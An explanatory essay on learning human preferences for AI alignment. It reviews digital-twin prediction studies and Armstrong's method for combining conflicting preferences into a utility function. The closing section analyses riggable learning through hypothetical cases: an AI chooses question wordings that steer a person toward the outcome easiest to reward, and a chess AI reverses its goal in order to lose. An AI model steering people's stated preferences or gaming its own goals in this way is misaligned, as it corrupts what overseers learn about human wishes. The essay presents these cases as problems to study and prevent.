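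Most of the repeated questions came from well-known psychology experiments, which may have been described in the models' training data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods. The twins were 74.8% accurate. The same model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with only demographic details, so more than 500 answers from each person added very little accuracy. Peng and colleagues also checked, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The correlation averaged 0.20, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people.

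*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared twins with an even simpler method, which predicts that everyone will give the average of other people's answers to the question. This method uses no information about the individual, yet it beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The table shows two of these comparisons alongside the General Social Survey result. The studies measured accuracy differently, so the figures are comparable only within each row.

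| Test | Language model | Same guess for everyone | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (Park and colleagues) | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
| Repeated questions from Twin-2K-500 (Ahn and colleagues) | 72.7% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| New studies with the same people (Ahn and colleagues) | 75.8% | 76.9% | No retest |

A newer model may explain part of the better result in the first row, since the twins in the other two rows used versions of GPT-4.1, from early 2025. But the newer model did no better than the average on economic games. It probably did well on the General Social Survey largely because people had just spent hours discussing related subjects. One-step hypotheticals in the narrower sense are about things a person has never considered, so they are likely to be more like the new studies.

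### What makes one person's answer different

Ahn and colleagues also worked out which part of people's answers the twins were missing. Imagine that the chimpanzee question uses a scale from 0 (keep it) to 10 (release it). The average answer is 7, and Maya answers 3. The difference of −4 might have three parts:

- −1 because Maya gives lower numbers than most people to nearly every question
- −2 because of what she thinks about this question in particular
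- −1 by chance, which might not appear if she answered again

In Twin-2K-500, where people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, general tendencies accounted for 6% of the variance in such differences, views on particular questions for 55%, and chance for 39%. The twins recovered about a third of the variance from general tendencies but only about a tenth of the variance from views on particular questions. Most of what they missed was stable, because a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the variance from those views, but no earlier answer exists for a one-step hypothetical.

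This result is discouraging for the method in the violin example, which relies on habits that carry over from one object to another. It doesn't rule the method out, because Leo's reaction to the word "handmade" is more specific than a tendency to give low numbers. But if most differences between people's answers are specific to the question, an AI may still predict poorly what Leo would pay for a violin, even after observing him buy a hundred other things.

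Asking other people the same question helps more. Ahn and colleagues used other participants' answers to each question to train a simple statistical model of how answers related to people's backgrounds. For people outside the training data, the model explained 15% of the variance in how their answers differed from the average, compared with 5% for the twins. In the new studies, the figures were 9% and 4%. Putting the question to a few hundred other people first would therefore help someone predict Maya's reaction to the chimpanzee.

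Armstrong did not expect an AI's estimate of a person's preferences to be very accurate. He thought an estimate could be far from the ideal and still avoid terrible outcomes, because a very intelligent AI should recognize what people would obviously reject. For example, an AI might consider ending all human company because relationships can be painful, but it would know that almost everyone would hate this. The studies of twins give his view some support, since language models are much better at predicting what people in general will say than how one person will differ. That ability may be enough to protect Maya from disasters that nearly everyone fears, but it offers less protection for things that matter to her and few other people.

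### How predictions go wrong

Average accuracy can hide several kinds of error, and each needs its own check.

Twins often resemble one another too much. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of 164 measures. Comparing the standard deviations of the two sets of answers is enough to detect this. An AI that relied on such twins might conclude that nearly everyone mildly favours releasing the chimpanzee, and overlook the people who would be outraged if the zoo kept it and those who would find the idea ridiculous.

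Correcting the spread does not necessarily improve individual predictions. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on people's answers. The typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model recovered less than half as much of people's views on particular questions as it had before. The twins now differed from one another about as much as people do, but their differences often did not match those between the people they represented.

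A better check is to shuffle the predictions so that each person gets someone else's twin. If the twins fit just as well, they contain no information specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues did this with the new studies, the variance that the twins explained fell from 4.4% to less than 0.04%. The twins had therefore captured some information specific to each person, though not much.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave several older models, including GPT-4, people's Facebook posts and had the models complete a personality questionnaire as those people. The models did best on people near the middle. For people with unusually high or low scores, whom the researchers examined separately, the predictions often stayed close to the centre, or were good at one end of the scale and poor at the other. Predictions made with the posts were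 not consistently better than those made without them. If preferences behave in the same way, a digital twin will be least reliable for people with the strongest feelings, whose preferences should have the greatest weight.

Stereotyping is harder to spot because the answers can look personal. Suppose Maya is young, lives in a city and votes for a green party. A twin might predict that she would release the chimpanzee because many people like her would, even though its data about her shows that she regularly visits the zoo and enjoys it. To detect this, a researcher can build a second twin from demographic details alone and check whether the full twin's answers are closer to the demographic twin's or to the real person's. Peng and colleagues found that the full twins' answers differed from the demographic twins' by 13% of the scale on average, and from the real people's by 25%. The newer simulations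 by Park and colleagues did better on a similar test, agreeing with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction.

Twins can also be too rational. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to protect them from a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% refused, but only 4% of the twins did. Questions that people reliably answer irrationally are good for finding this fault. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six models on 16 such effects that the Twin-2K-500 participants had shown. Each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. The participants became more willing to take risks when a question described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, but none of the three DeepSeek models did.

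This is a serious problem for anyone estimating Armstrong's map, which has to record how a person responds to each wording. A twin that gives the sensible answer whatever the wording would miss many of the contradictions he hoped to learn from. Changes over time may also be hard to predict. Zhang and Ma used answers people gave at different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that giving the models the date and recent events did little to improve their predictions. That study covered months, not times of day, but it gives little reason to expect that a twin could predict how Leo's answers differ between morning and evening.

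Sometimes a twin reproduces an effect only because the model's training data describes it. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins tend, as people do, to keep an option selected for them in advance. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one. The trolley problem is likewise a poor test of whether an AI can predict one-step answers, because language models are trained on many discussions of it. Researchers need to write new questions and keep them private until the test is over.

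The last two faults are uneven accuracy across groups of people and bias on particular subjects. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Researchers can detect this unevenness by calculating accuracy separately for each group. The twins' answers were also more favourable to technology than the real people's answers, for instance in being more accepting of hiring by algorithm and treating targeted advertising as less intrusive. Errors like these don't cancel out when an AI adds up many predictions, so researchers should check whether the errors on different subjects are biased in the same direction.

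### Checking an answer nobody will give

These checks compare predictions with answers people actually gave. Maya hears only one of the 210 versions of the chimpanzee question, so nobody can check the AI's predictions for her on the other 209, but a questioner can test the method that produced them. The AI first records a prediction for every version, and the questioner then picks one at random and asks it. If 400 people each answer one randomly chosen version and the AI predicts 300 of the answers correctly, its accuracy over the whole list, for people like these, is probably between 71% and 79%. The choice has to be random, because a questioner who asked only the versions that are easiest to predict would learn little about the others.

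Such a test covers only the kinds of question on the list. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which the researchers fix their method in advance and then predict whether 30 new people would buy 20 new products at stated prices. Leo's violin would fit well in this test. New material matters because a model can predict much less accurately outside the studies it was trained on. Ahn and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 170 social science studies accounted for 7.6% of the variance in people's differences from the average in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies it had not seen. A model without this training accounted for 1.8% in the unseen studies.

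Marking each prediction right or wrong is also unfair when a person has no settled view. If Maya would favour release half the times she might be asked, nobody can predict her answer better than a coin toss, and the best prediction is a 50% chance that she would favour it. So the AI should give probabilities, and the questioner can check whether people say yes about 70% of the time when the AI gives yes a 70% chance.

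Even that is not enough. Suppose 70% of people favour release. An AI that gives everyone a 70% chance of saying yes will pass, though it knows nothing about Maya. The Brier score can tell such an AI apart from a better one. It is the average of

(predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a lower score is better. The AI that says 70% for everyone scores 0.21. Another AI correctly divides people into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of saying yes and the other with a 50% chance. Its probabilities are just as reliable, but it scores 0.17 because it knows more about individuals. Park and colleagues used this score for 200 of their participants.

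Doctors face a harder version of the problem when a patient can no longer make decisions and has left no instructions. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend their proposal for a language model that would learn from a patient's writing and records to predict which treatment the patient would have chosen. They report that other researchers have built a similar early prototype with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. Its developers considered this at least as good as typical accuracy estimates for the people who usually decide on a patient's behalf.

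Nobody can confirm such a prediction with the patient. Even a patient who recovers may answer differently than they would have before, because serious illness can change what people want. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on healthy people who can answer questions about imaginary illnesses and, where possible, on patients who answered shortly before they lost the ability to decide. They accept that this does not remove the uncertainty. The test assumes that people who can answer are similar to those who can't. That assumption is safer for Maya's 209 unasked questions, because the one she heard was chosen purely at random.

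Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that such a predictor would be useful even if it were accurate. If the patient's emails and records show what they wanted, doctors and relatives would do better to read the relevant passages themselves. Otherwise, the model must rely on patterns in the wider population, though its answer appears to represent the patient's own view. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds the patient's own statements and shows when and where they made them.

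One-step hypotheticals don't fall entirely on the second side of this dilemma. The person has never considered the question, but their earlier statements can be relevant without settling it. If Maya once wrote that no animal should stay in a cage once it understands what a cage is, that is good evidence of what she would want for the signing chimpanzee. An AI could therefore list the statements that support each prediction. If it found none, the questioner should treat the prediction as a guess about people in general.

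The questioner should get Maya's answer before showing her the AI's prediction. Showing her the prediction first and asking whether it is right could save a lot of effort, but it is a weak test of the prediction. The volunteers in the Swedish park often accepted and defended the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier, and Maya would have no earlier answer to compare with the AI's. Earp and colleagues mention a similar suggestion for patients, in which the model would draft instructions about future treatment and the person would approve or edit them while still able to do so.

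## Combining contradictory answers into one utility function

After all the questions and predictions, the AI has a very long list of partial preferences, and many of them conflict. Maya may want the zoo to "let the chimpanzee go" but not to "give it up", and she still enjoys looking at the cages. Armstrong's June 2019 agenda outlines how to turn such a list into a utility function:

1. Group the answers that express the same preference.
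2. Give each preference a weight.
3. Extend each preference to situations the person never considered.
4. Combine the preferences into one set of numbers.
5. Use the person's meta-preferences to change the weights, then combine again.

He worked through these steps for the robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs in *Full toy model for preference learning*.

### Grouping and weighing

The robot answers the same question a little differently each time. Suppose a questioner asks it, in many wordings, how much better a red cube is in the red-cube bin than in the blue-egg bin. The AI records the answers as one preference, with an average weight of 20 and a standard deviation to show how much they varied. Otherwise, ten wordings of one question would count as ten preferences. The robot also slightly prefers some floor squares to others, with a weight of 0.001, and the AI should learn to ignore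 this.

For the robot, Armstrong assumes that a learning algorithm can tell which differences are noise. He says this part of the example would benefit most from a real system. With Maya, the AI would have to decide whether "let it go" and "give it up" are two versions of one question or two different questions. Her meta-preferences might help, because someone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and the AI could use that idea to group the biased judgements.

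A weight measures both how much better one outcome is than another and how much the person cares about getting it. Armstrong thinks these could differ in other kinds of agent but generally go together in humans.

A commenter on the robot example doubted that people could supply such numbers, because they struggle to use one scale consistently for things that differ greatly in importance, and may not realise it. For example, someone might rate losing a wallet 8 out of 10 for badness and losing a leg 10. If the AI used these ratings as weights, it would treat losing five wallets as just as bad as losing four legs. The commenter wanted the AI to learn about such distortions from evidence other than survey answers.

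Armstrong's *Relative exchange rate between preferences* suggests a partial remedy: copying how people actually trade one thing for another instead of choosing a formula in advance. If someone would give up any number of wallets to save a leg, the ratings were wrong. But the AI would need these exchange rates for situations where the person has far more or far less of something than they do now, so it would again depend on judgements like the rich Victor's about poverty.

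The AI also has to put different preferences on a common scale. In another of Armstrong's examples, a world contains 100 people. Under one preference, more smiles are always better. Under the other, it gets creepy when 95 or more people are smiling, and worse with each extra smile. Armstrong divides each preference by the gap between its best world and its average world. This gap is large for the first preference and tiny for the second, which is indifferent between most worlds. Dividing by such a small gap gives the second preference so much influence that the best world has 94 smiles, unless that preference has less than about 1/240 of the first's weight.

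Armstrong defends this by arguing that the second preference rules out only a few worlds, so it can count heavily for those without much effect elsewhere. But he calls the choice of scale somewhat arbitrary, and here it affects the result far more than any plausible error in the person's weights.

### Extending a preference to new cases

A person who avoids a dark alley for fear of being mugged has judged only one alley. The AI has to extend that judgement to every possible world, perhaps as a dislike of violence and theft, without bringing in everything else the person cares about. Without this step, the utility function could agree with all of Maya's answers and still be useless in any situation she wasn't asked about.

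Armstrong expects the AI to use the ideas that usually accompany a concept. People who want "natural" products often assume the products are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. Those ideas may still make sense in a future where nobody can say what counts as natural.

The sorting robot shows how this can go wrong. When a purple cube arrives on the belt, the robot could ignore it, treat it as partly a red cube and scale the reward down, or use the two spare bins in the room for in-between objects. Its judgements about red cubes and blue eggs fit all three policies equally well. Armstrong says the choice will depend on the learning algorithm, the designers' default settings or the robot's meta-preferences.

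Then a purple object with twenty faces arrives. The robot relies mainly on colour, which doesn't help here, so it turns to the sharpness of the edges and treats the object as more like a cube. A robot that gave more weight to overall roundness might treat it as an egg.

A much more serious case is Wei Dai's question of which physical systems have pleasant experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't yet answer it. In the people we know, pleasure goes together with a living brain, certain behaviour and reports of feeling good, but an unfamiliar physical system might have only some of these. Armstrong treats the difficulty as part of linking symbols to the world, which moves it to an earlier stage of the project without making it easier. If a preference for pleasant experiences had a high weight and the AI misjudged which systems have them, it might fill the world with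 systems that feel nothing.

Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). Two people might say they want to stay healthy and agree about every medical decision available today. If technology later let people replace their organs with machines, one might be happy to become a cyborg and the other horrified.

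A commenter replied that extending patterns to new cases is a central problem of machine learning, which researchers will have to solve before they can build a very capable AI. Such an AI, the commenter said, could find every reasonable way to extend a person's answers, invent cases where the extensions disagree, and ask about those. Steiner answered that no algorithm can determine the right extension from the training data alone, so the missing information has to come from people, who often give poor answers about remote cases.

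The commenter's proposal works fairly well for health, because "Would you still be healthy if your heart were a machine?" is a good one-step hypothetical that many people could answer. It is much less useful for Dai's problem, because asking Dai whether a strange system is conscious won't help if he doesn't know either.

Armstrong later studied this problem in its own right, calling it concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, describes it as extending an AI's concepts sensibly when the world turns out to be different. One example is "mass", which physicists had to rethink when they learned about special relativity.

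### Why adding the answers fails

Armstrong's first method of combining preferences was to add them up. Suppose someone is choosing between apple pie (A), brownies (B), cheesecake (C), doughnuts (D) and éclairs (E), and has five partial preferences, each with a weight of 1:

A > B, A > C, B > C, B > D, B > E

For each preference, the AI adds ½ to the preferred dessert's score and subtracts ½ from the other's. Apple pie and brownies then tie with a score of 1, although the person prefers apple pie in the only direct comparison between them. Brownies reach the same score because they appear in more comparisons. If the person also preferred brownies to fudge, brownies would score higher than apple pie.

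Adding also exaggerates differences. The first and third preferences alone put apple pie 1 above cheesecake. When the AI includes A > C, which the person holds with a weight of only 1, the gap grows to 2.

The questioner could ask for the missing comparison between apple pie and doughnuts. But the person might answer by reasoning that apple pie beats brownies and brownies beat doughnuts. That answer would be a composite preference, which the questioner should leave out.

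### The least-squares rule

In *Toy model piece #5*, Armstrong instead treats each weight as a statement about the gap between two outcomes. If a person prefers one outcome to another with weight w, the utilities should ideally differ by w. When the stated gaps can't all be right, the AI chooses the utilities that minimise

sum of w × [w − (U(better) − U(worse))]²

The expression in square brackets is the difference between the stated gap and the assigned one. Squaring it makes large differences count much more than small ones, and multiplying by w gives strong preferences more weight. If one preference covers several pairs of outcomes, the AI averages the squared differences for those pairs.

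To apply this to the desserts, set brownies at 0. Doughnuts and éclairs each appear in only one comparison, so they go exactly 1 below. Apple pie and cheesecake end up the same distance x above and below brownies, and the AI minimises

2(1 − x)² + (1 − 2x)²

This gives x = 2/3, so apple pie is 4/3 above cheesecake, a compromise between the gap of 1 that the person stated directly and the gap of 2 implied by their comparisons with brownies.

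| Dessert | Adding | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Apple pie | 1 | 0.67 |
| Brownies | 1 | 0 |
| Cheesecake | −1 | −0.67 |
| Doughnuts | −0.5 | −1 |
| Éclairs | −0.5 | −1 |

The two methods also rank cheesecake and doughnuts differently, though the person never compared them. The least-squares rule ranks cheesecake higher because the person only mildly preferred apple pie to it.

When two answers directly oppose each other, least squares gives the same result as adding them. If Maya favours release with weight 4 under one wording and keeping the chimpanzee with weight 2 under another, release wins by 4 − 2 = 2. If both wordings had favoured release with those weights, adding would give a gap of 6, but least squares would give about 3.3, because giving much the same answer twice doesn't make the preference twice as strong.

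Sometimes the preferences don't connect all the outcomes. If the person had compared only apple pie with cheesecake and brownies with doughnuts, nothing would show how the first pair ranks against the second. Armstrong gives each unconnected group the same average utility because, as he told a reader, the AI has no information that distinguishes the groups. This is a reasonable default, but it turns a lack of information into a definite ranking, and the robot example shows how odd the result can be.

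### The sorting robot's utility function

The robot has these preferences, all with everything else held fixed:

| Judgement | Weight for red cubes | Weight for blue eggs |
|---|---|---|
| The correct bin is better than the wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| The correct bin is better than the floor | 12 | 9 |
| The floor is better than the wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| The floor is better than the conveyor belt | 2 | 0 |
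| Each step to the right along the belt is bad | 1 | 1 |

The first three contradict each other. Moving a red cube from the wrong bin to the floor and then to the correct bin should be an improvement of 12 + 12 = 24, but the robot rates the whole improvement at 20.

Set the floor at 0, the correct bin at x and the wrong bin at −x. For red cubes the AI minimises

20(20 − 2x)² + 24(12 − x)²

The 24 combines the two preferences of weight 12, which have the same error. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2,176 = 208x, so x = 10.46. This is between the 10 that the first judgement implies and the 12 that the other two imply. The same calculation with weights of 17, 9 and 9 gives 8.60 for blue eggs.

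The conveyor belt carries objects out of the room if nobody picks them up. Letting a red cube leave lowers utility by 4.44. For blue eggs, Armstrong made every placement preference 3 weaker than the matching one for cubes, so the preference for putting them on the floor rather than the belt would have a weight of −1. Weights can't be negative, so that preference disappears, and no remaining preference links eggs on the belt with eggs anywhere else.

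The rule therefore centres the scores on zero. From left to right on the belt, an egg scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and it scores −2 once it has left the room. Armstrong remarks that the common-sense scores would run from 0 down to −4. With the centred scores, a robot that couldn't reach a bin before time ran out would have a reason to put an egg at the left end of the belt instead of leaving it on the floor.

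### What meta-preferences change

The robot has two ordinary meta-preferences. The first, with a weight of 1, is that it should treat red cubes and blue eggs symmetrically. Armstrong applies it by moving each bin weight toward its counterpart by 1, which gives 19, 11 and 11 for cubes and 18, 10 and 10 for eggs. The least-squares rule then gives about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs, compared with 10.46 and 8.60 before. A meta-preference of weight 1.5 would have made the cube and egg values equal, because the original weights differed by 3.

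The second meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is that only judgements involving the bins should matter. The only judgements that don't involve the bins are the two about the belt, which have weights of 2 and 1. The meta-preference reduces both weights to zero, so the belt drops out of the utility function and the strange egg scores disappear. A weight of 2 is enough to remove a penalty of 4.44 because the AI applies meta-preferences to the weights before it calculates any utilities.

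This arithmetic limits how much a weak meta-preference can change a strong preference. The robot's wish for simplicity could have reduced a bin preference from 20 to 18 at most. Likewise, if Maya only weakly wishes to believe any long theory that convinces her, that wish can't change her love of her children much.

It gives less protection to small preferences. Imagine someone who has a mild wish, with a weight of 2, to be more serious, and who also enjoys a hundred trivial things, such as humming, window seats and bad puns, each with a weight of 2 or less. If this meta-preference subtracts 2 from each of those weights, it deletes all hundred preferences, though together they may matter far more to the person than seriousness does.

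Steiner objects that people often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. He would trust an AI less with each extra layer of such reasoning. Armstrong starts from a fixed method and lets meta-preferences modify it, so a weak meta-preference can't take over the whole process, but a strong and foolish one still could.

Meta-preferences may also be hard to identify. Armstrong once ranked the *Star Wars* films and noticed that he was creating an order that hadn't existed before. He was sure which films were best and worst, but the middle depended on his mood and on which criteria came to mind. He avoided circular rankings, favoured arguments he could defend in public, and hoped to place *Revenge of the Sith* higher than it ended up. Afterwards, he wasn't sure that all three were meta-preferences, and he thought that part of his agenda might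 need improving.

Some meta-preferences refer to themselves, such as "Simple meta-preferences should count for less", which is itself simple. Armstrong's method puts meta-preferences in levels and lets each one affect only those at lower levels. He left the self-referential ones as an unsolved problem.

### Penalising answers that vary

A person can also have preferences about how the synthesis works. The robot's third meta-preference is that the AI should subtract each preference's standard deviation from its weight, so that inconsistent answers count for less. This reduces the values to 9 for cubes and 8.40 for eggs. The AI then mixes the new and old utility functions according to the strength of this meta-preference and a default weight for the standard method. If the two were equal, the final values would be halfway between the old and new ones, at 9.42 and 8.81.

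The default weight therefore matters, and the designers have to choose it. Earlier steps needed only the relative strengths of preferences, but this step weighs the person's wish against a number that comes from outside the person.

Penalising variation can also rank a weaker preference above a stronger one. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a 2019 discussion, loved his children and liked chocolate, but was much more likely to be fed up with his children at any given moment than to stop liking chocolate. He wanted an AI to respect the greater, less consistent preference. Suppose his answers about his children average 20 with a standard deviation of 14, and his answers about chocolate average 8 with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives his children a score of 6 and chocolate a score of 7.

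Part of the problem is that the formula uses one weight to represent both how much the person cares and how sure the AI is. If the AI lowers a weight because it is unsure of it, it also treats the person as caring less. A statistician would normally keep 20 as the estimate and give it less influence on the result. Armstrong's formula could do this if it used separate numbers for the size of a preference and for confidence in it, but the AI would then have more to estimate.

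### Preferences about oneself

A weighted sum works better for some kinds of preference than others. Armstrong wants to reduce both poverty and existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential), and he wouldn't mind if maximising the sum led him to work on only one of them. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but he would complain if maximising the sum led him never to read again.

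He calls preferences of the second kind identity preferences, because they concern the sort of person he wants to be, and he suggests combining them with a smooth minimum. If G and R are his scores for generosity and reading, and he weights them equally, the result is

(e^(−G) × G + e^(−R) × R) ÷ (e^(−G) + e^(−R))

The lower score gets more weight. If both scores are 2, the result is 2. If one is 0 and the other is 4, the total is still 4, but the result falls to about 0.07. An AI maximising this result would therefore try not to neglect either.

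In the robot's case, a second robot is sorting in the same room. Before starting, the first robot says it doesn't care which of them does the work. Once they start, it badly wants to keep up. The smaller of 2S and S + T describes this wish, where S is its own score and T is the other's. When it is behind, say 3 to 5, only its own successes raise the result. When it is ahead, successes by either robot count equally. Armstrong uses a smoothed version, since real answers would not change so abruptly. He adds that if the robot wants to be judged by what it will care about later, the AI should use its wish to keep up, even though the robot would have predicted that it wouldn't care who did the work.

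A smooth minimum needs a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every reading score doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but under the smooth minimum it would leave reading with almost no influence. Armstrong suggests basing the zero on the person's idea of the status quo. The AI could also ask people which of their preferences they are willing to trade off completely.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) developed similar rules in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They start from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and consider conflicts among one person's values as well as conflicts between people.

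### Extreme and ambiguous situations

Armstrong gives less weight to judgements about extreme situations, even if the person feels certain about them, and he treats some of these judgements as factual mistakes. For example, people often imagine that achieving a goal will satisfy them for years, when they would soon get used to it.

For situations where the person's values give no clear answer, he suggests a small penalty, so that the AI avoids them unless it has a good reason not to. In the last part of the robot example, the conveyor belt starts to deliver objects that change shape, float or glow. The robot can press a button to stop them. Suppose an object counts as half a red cube and half a blue egg. Using the belt penalties, letting it leave might cost

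½ × 4.44 + ½ × 2 = 3.22

Putting the object in the wrong bin might reduce utility by 4.30 or 5.23, depending on which bin was wrong. If the robot gives more weight to possible losses than possible gains, pressing the button to avoid the object could be worth up to 3.22.

However, the calculation works only if the belt penalties are still in the utility function. After the second meta-preference has deleted them, the robot can ignore the strange objects without penalty, so it has no reason to press the button. Its wish for tidier values has removed its caution as a side effect, even though the robot didn't mention strange objects when it stated that wish.

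### Whether one function can represent a person

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values can't be compared. In the blue egg example, the robot has no preference between an egg on the floor and an egg on the belt, but the synthesis gives it one. Similarly, a person might have preferences about friendship and about artistic achievement, but none that compare the two. Leaving them unranked would be more faithful to the person, but the AI would then need some other rule for choosing between them.

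In the 2019 discussion, one commenter defended a utility function as a fair compromise because no AI could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences. He suggested treating an inconsistent person as a collection of smaller agents, each with consistent preferences, and combining those preferences as one might for a group.

The commenter who wrote about the children and the chocolate objected that an AI would also need a theory of which inconsistencies are mistakes and which are worth respecting. If people can be inconsistent in arbitrary ways, almost any change will be worse by the standards of some part of them. Armstrong leaves much of that judgment to meta-preferences, which works only where people have sensible views about their own inconsistencies.

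One reader of the June agenda remained unconvinced that a utility function was the right kind of object, but he accepted that an AI would need some formal way to synthesise preferences and that a utility function was one possible result. Much of Armstrong's procedure would still apply if the result were something else, since preferences would also have to be grouped, weighed and extended.

### What "adequate" rests on

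Armstrong's general defence is that the details needn't be right. In *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, he supposes that one utility function P represents what a person would choose and another, H, represents their pleasure. An AI maximises

U = qP + (1 − q)H

If q is 5%, people are generally happy, and they get what they choose unless it would make them unhappy. If q is 95%, they get what they choose unless it would cause huge misery. These futures are very different, but Armstrong thinks that both are fine and that few people would risk the survival of the universe to change q within this range. The disasters are near the ends of the scale, such as at 0%, where people are happy but their choices count for nothing.

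A commenter found this too vague and asked why, if 0% is a disaster, 5% isn't close enough to be one too. The commenter added that if moving from 100% to 5% halved the value of P, and P was the correct utility function, the loss would be as bad as a 50% chance of human extinction. Armstrong admitted that the argument was vague but rejected the idea of a correct function. In his view, a person has some of both preferences, q has no true value, and what matters is that every preference has some positive influence on the future.

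A small weight doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the AI has to divide a fixed amount of resources between P and H, with q at 5%. The share that goes to P depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value:

| How value grows with resources | Share for P |
|---|---|
| In proportion | 0% |
| With the square root | 0.28% |
| With the logarithm | 5% |

Armstrong expects most preferences to have diminishing returns, as in the second and third rows, and he expects the future to be enormous. In a universe of a billion galaxies, even 0.28% is nearly three million galaxies. But in the first row P gets nothing, however large the universe is. A smooth minimum would protect P better, and Armstrong said it might be the better choice here.

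His defence also assumes that the list of preferences includes the ones that would rule out a disaster. If combining Maya's views on pain and freedom produced a reason to kill everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone should outweigh it, provided the AI recorded that preference and extended it correctly. Armstrong's greatest fear was that he would keep patching the scheme until he could think of no more problems, even though some might remain.

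It is also unclear what anyone could check the result against. A reader pointed out that once people have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to compare the AI's answer with. Armstrong agreed, and said this was partly why he talked about synthesising preferences instead of learning them. He suggested running the procedure in complicated artificial worlds to see whether the results matched people's expectations. In the robot's simple world, he could see at a glance that the blue eggs on the belt had the wrong scores. A similar mistake could be much harder to spot in a person's utility function, which would combine millions of preferences, most of them predicted.

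## Keeping the questioner from steering the result

So far, nobody questioning Maya has had a reason to prefer one answer over another. If the wording of a question swayed her, it did so by accident. But an AI might be rewarded for giving Maya what she wants while it is still learning what that is. It would then do better if she wanted something easy to provide. In his June 2019 agenda, Armstrong warned that a questioner in this position could steer the result, and he wanted to remove its incentive to do so.

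### A question that pays better

Suppose an AI has to find out whether Maya wants the zoo to keep the signing chimpanzee or release it, and then arrange whichever she prefers. Keeping it is simple, so the AI earns 10 if that is what she wants. Releasing it means finding a sanctuary and hoping the animal settles in, so the AI expects to earn only 4. It can choose between two wordings:

- Wording A: "Should the zoo give up an animal that its visitors love?" The chance that Maya prefers keeping the chimpanzee is 0.8.
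- Wording B: "Should the zoo let the chimpanzee go?" The chance is 0.3.

The AI takes her answer as final, so it expects to earn

A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

B: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

and it asks A.

These probabilities could come from a public in which 30% would keep the chimpanzee under either wording, 20% would release it under either, and 50% would give an answer that depends on the wording. If Maya has a firm view, the AI earns the same whichever question it asks. If her answer depends on the wording, the AI earns 6 more by asking A. It therefore picks A in either case and has no reason to find out whether her view is firm.

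The AI doesn't have to want to deceive her. Both questions are short, and either could be the first she hears that week, so Armstrong's limits on the questioner allow both.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that would rule out this kind of steering. It treats a learning process as a rule that takes a history (everything the AI has done and observed) and assigns a probability to each reward function the person might have. In the zoo example, the rule is to believe whatever Maya says.

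A learning process is unriggable if nothing the AI does can change, on average, what it will end up learning. To check this, we weight each reward function by its probability and add them together. The total has to be the same for every way the AI could behave. But the two wordings give different totals:

A: 0.8 × (reward function for keeping) + 0.2 × (reward function for releasing)

B: 0.3 × (reward function for keeping) + 0.7 × (reward function for releasing)

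The process is therefore riggable.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the AI's actions can't change. The AI can then only gather evidence about those facts. In symbols, where w is a way the world might be,

P(R | history) = sum over all w of P(R | w) × P(w | history)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because nobody can expect honest evidence to push their beliefs in a particular direction. The zoo example is riggable, so it is also influenceable.

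Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Which type of learning this is depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, regardless of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
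| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

In the first row, either parent reveals the same fact. In the last, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle row, the child can't expect to gain by picking a parent, since each is equally likely to say "banker". But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world settles which career is right.

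An AI can still have a reason to influence an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it wants its own side to lose. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half whether or not it reverses the goal, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI reverses the goal.

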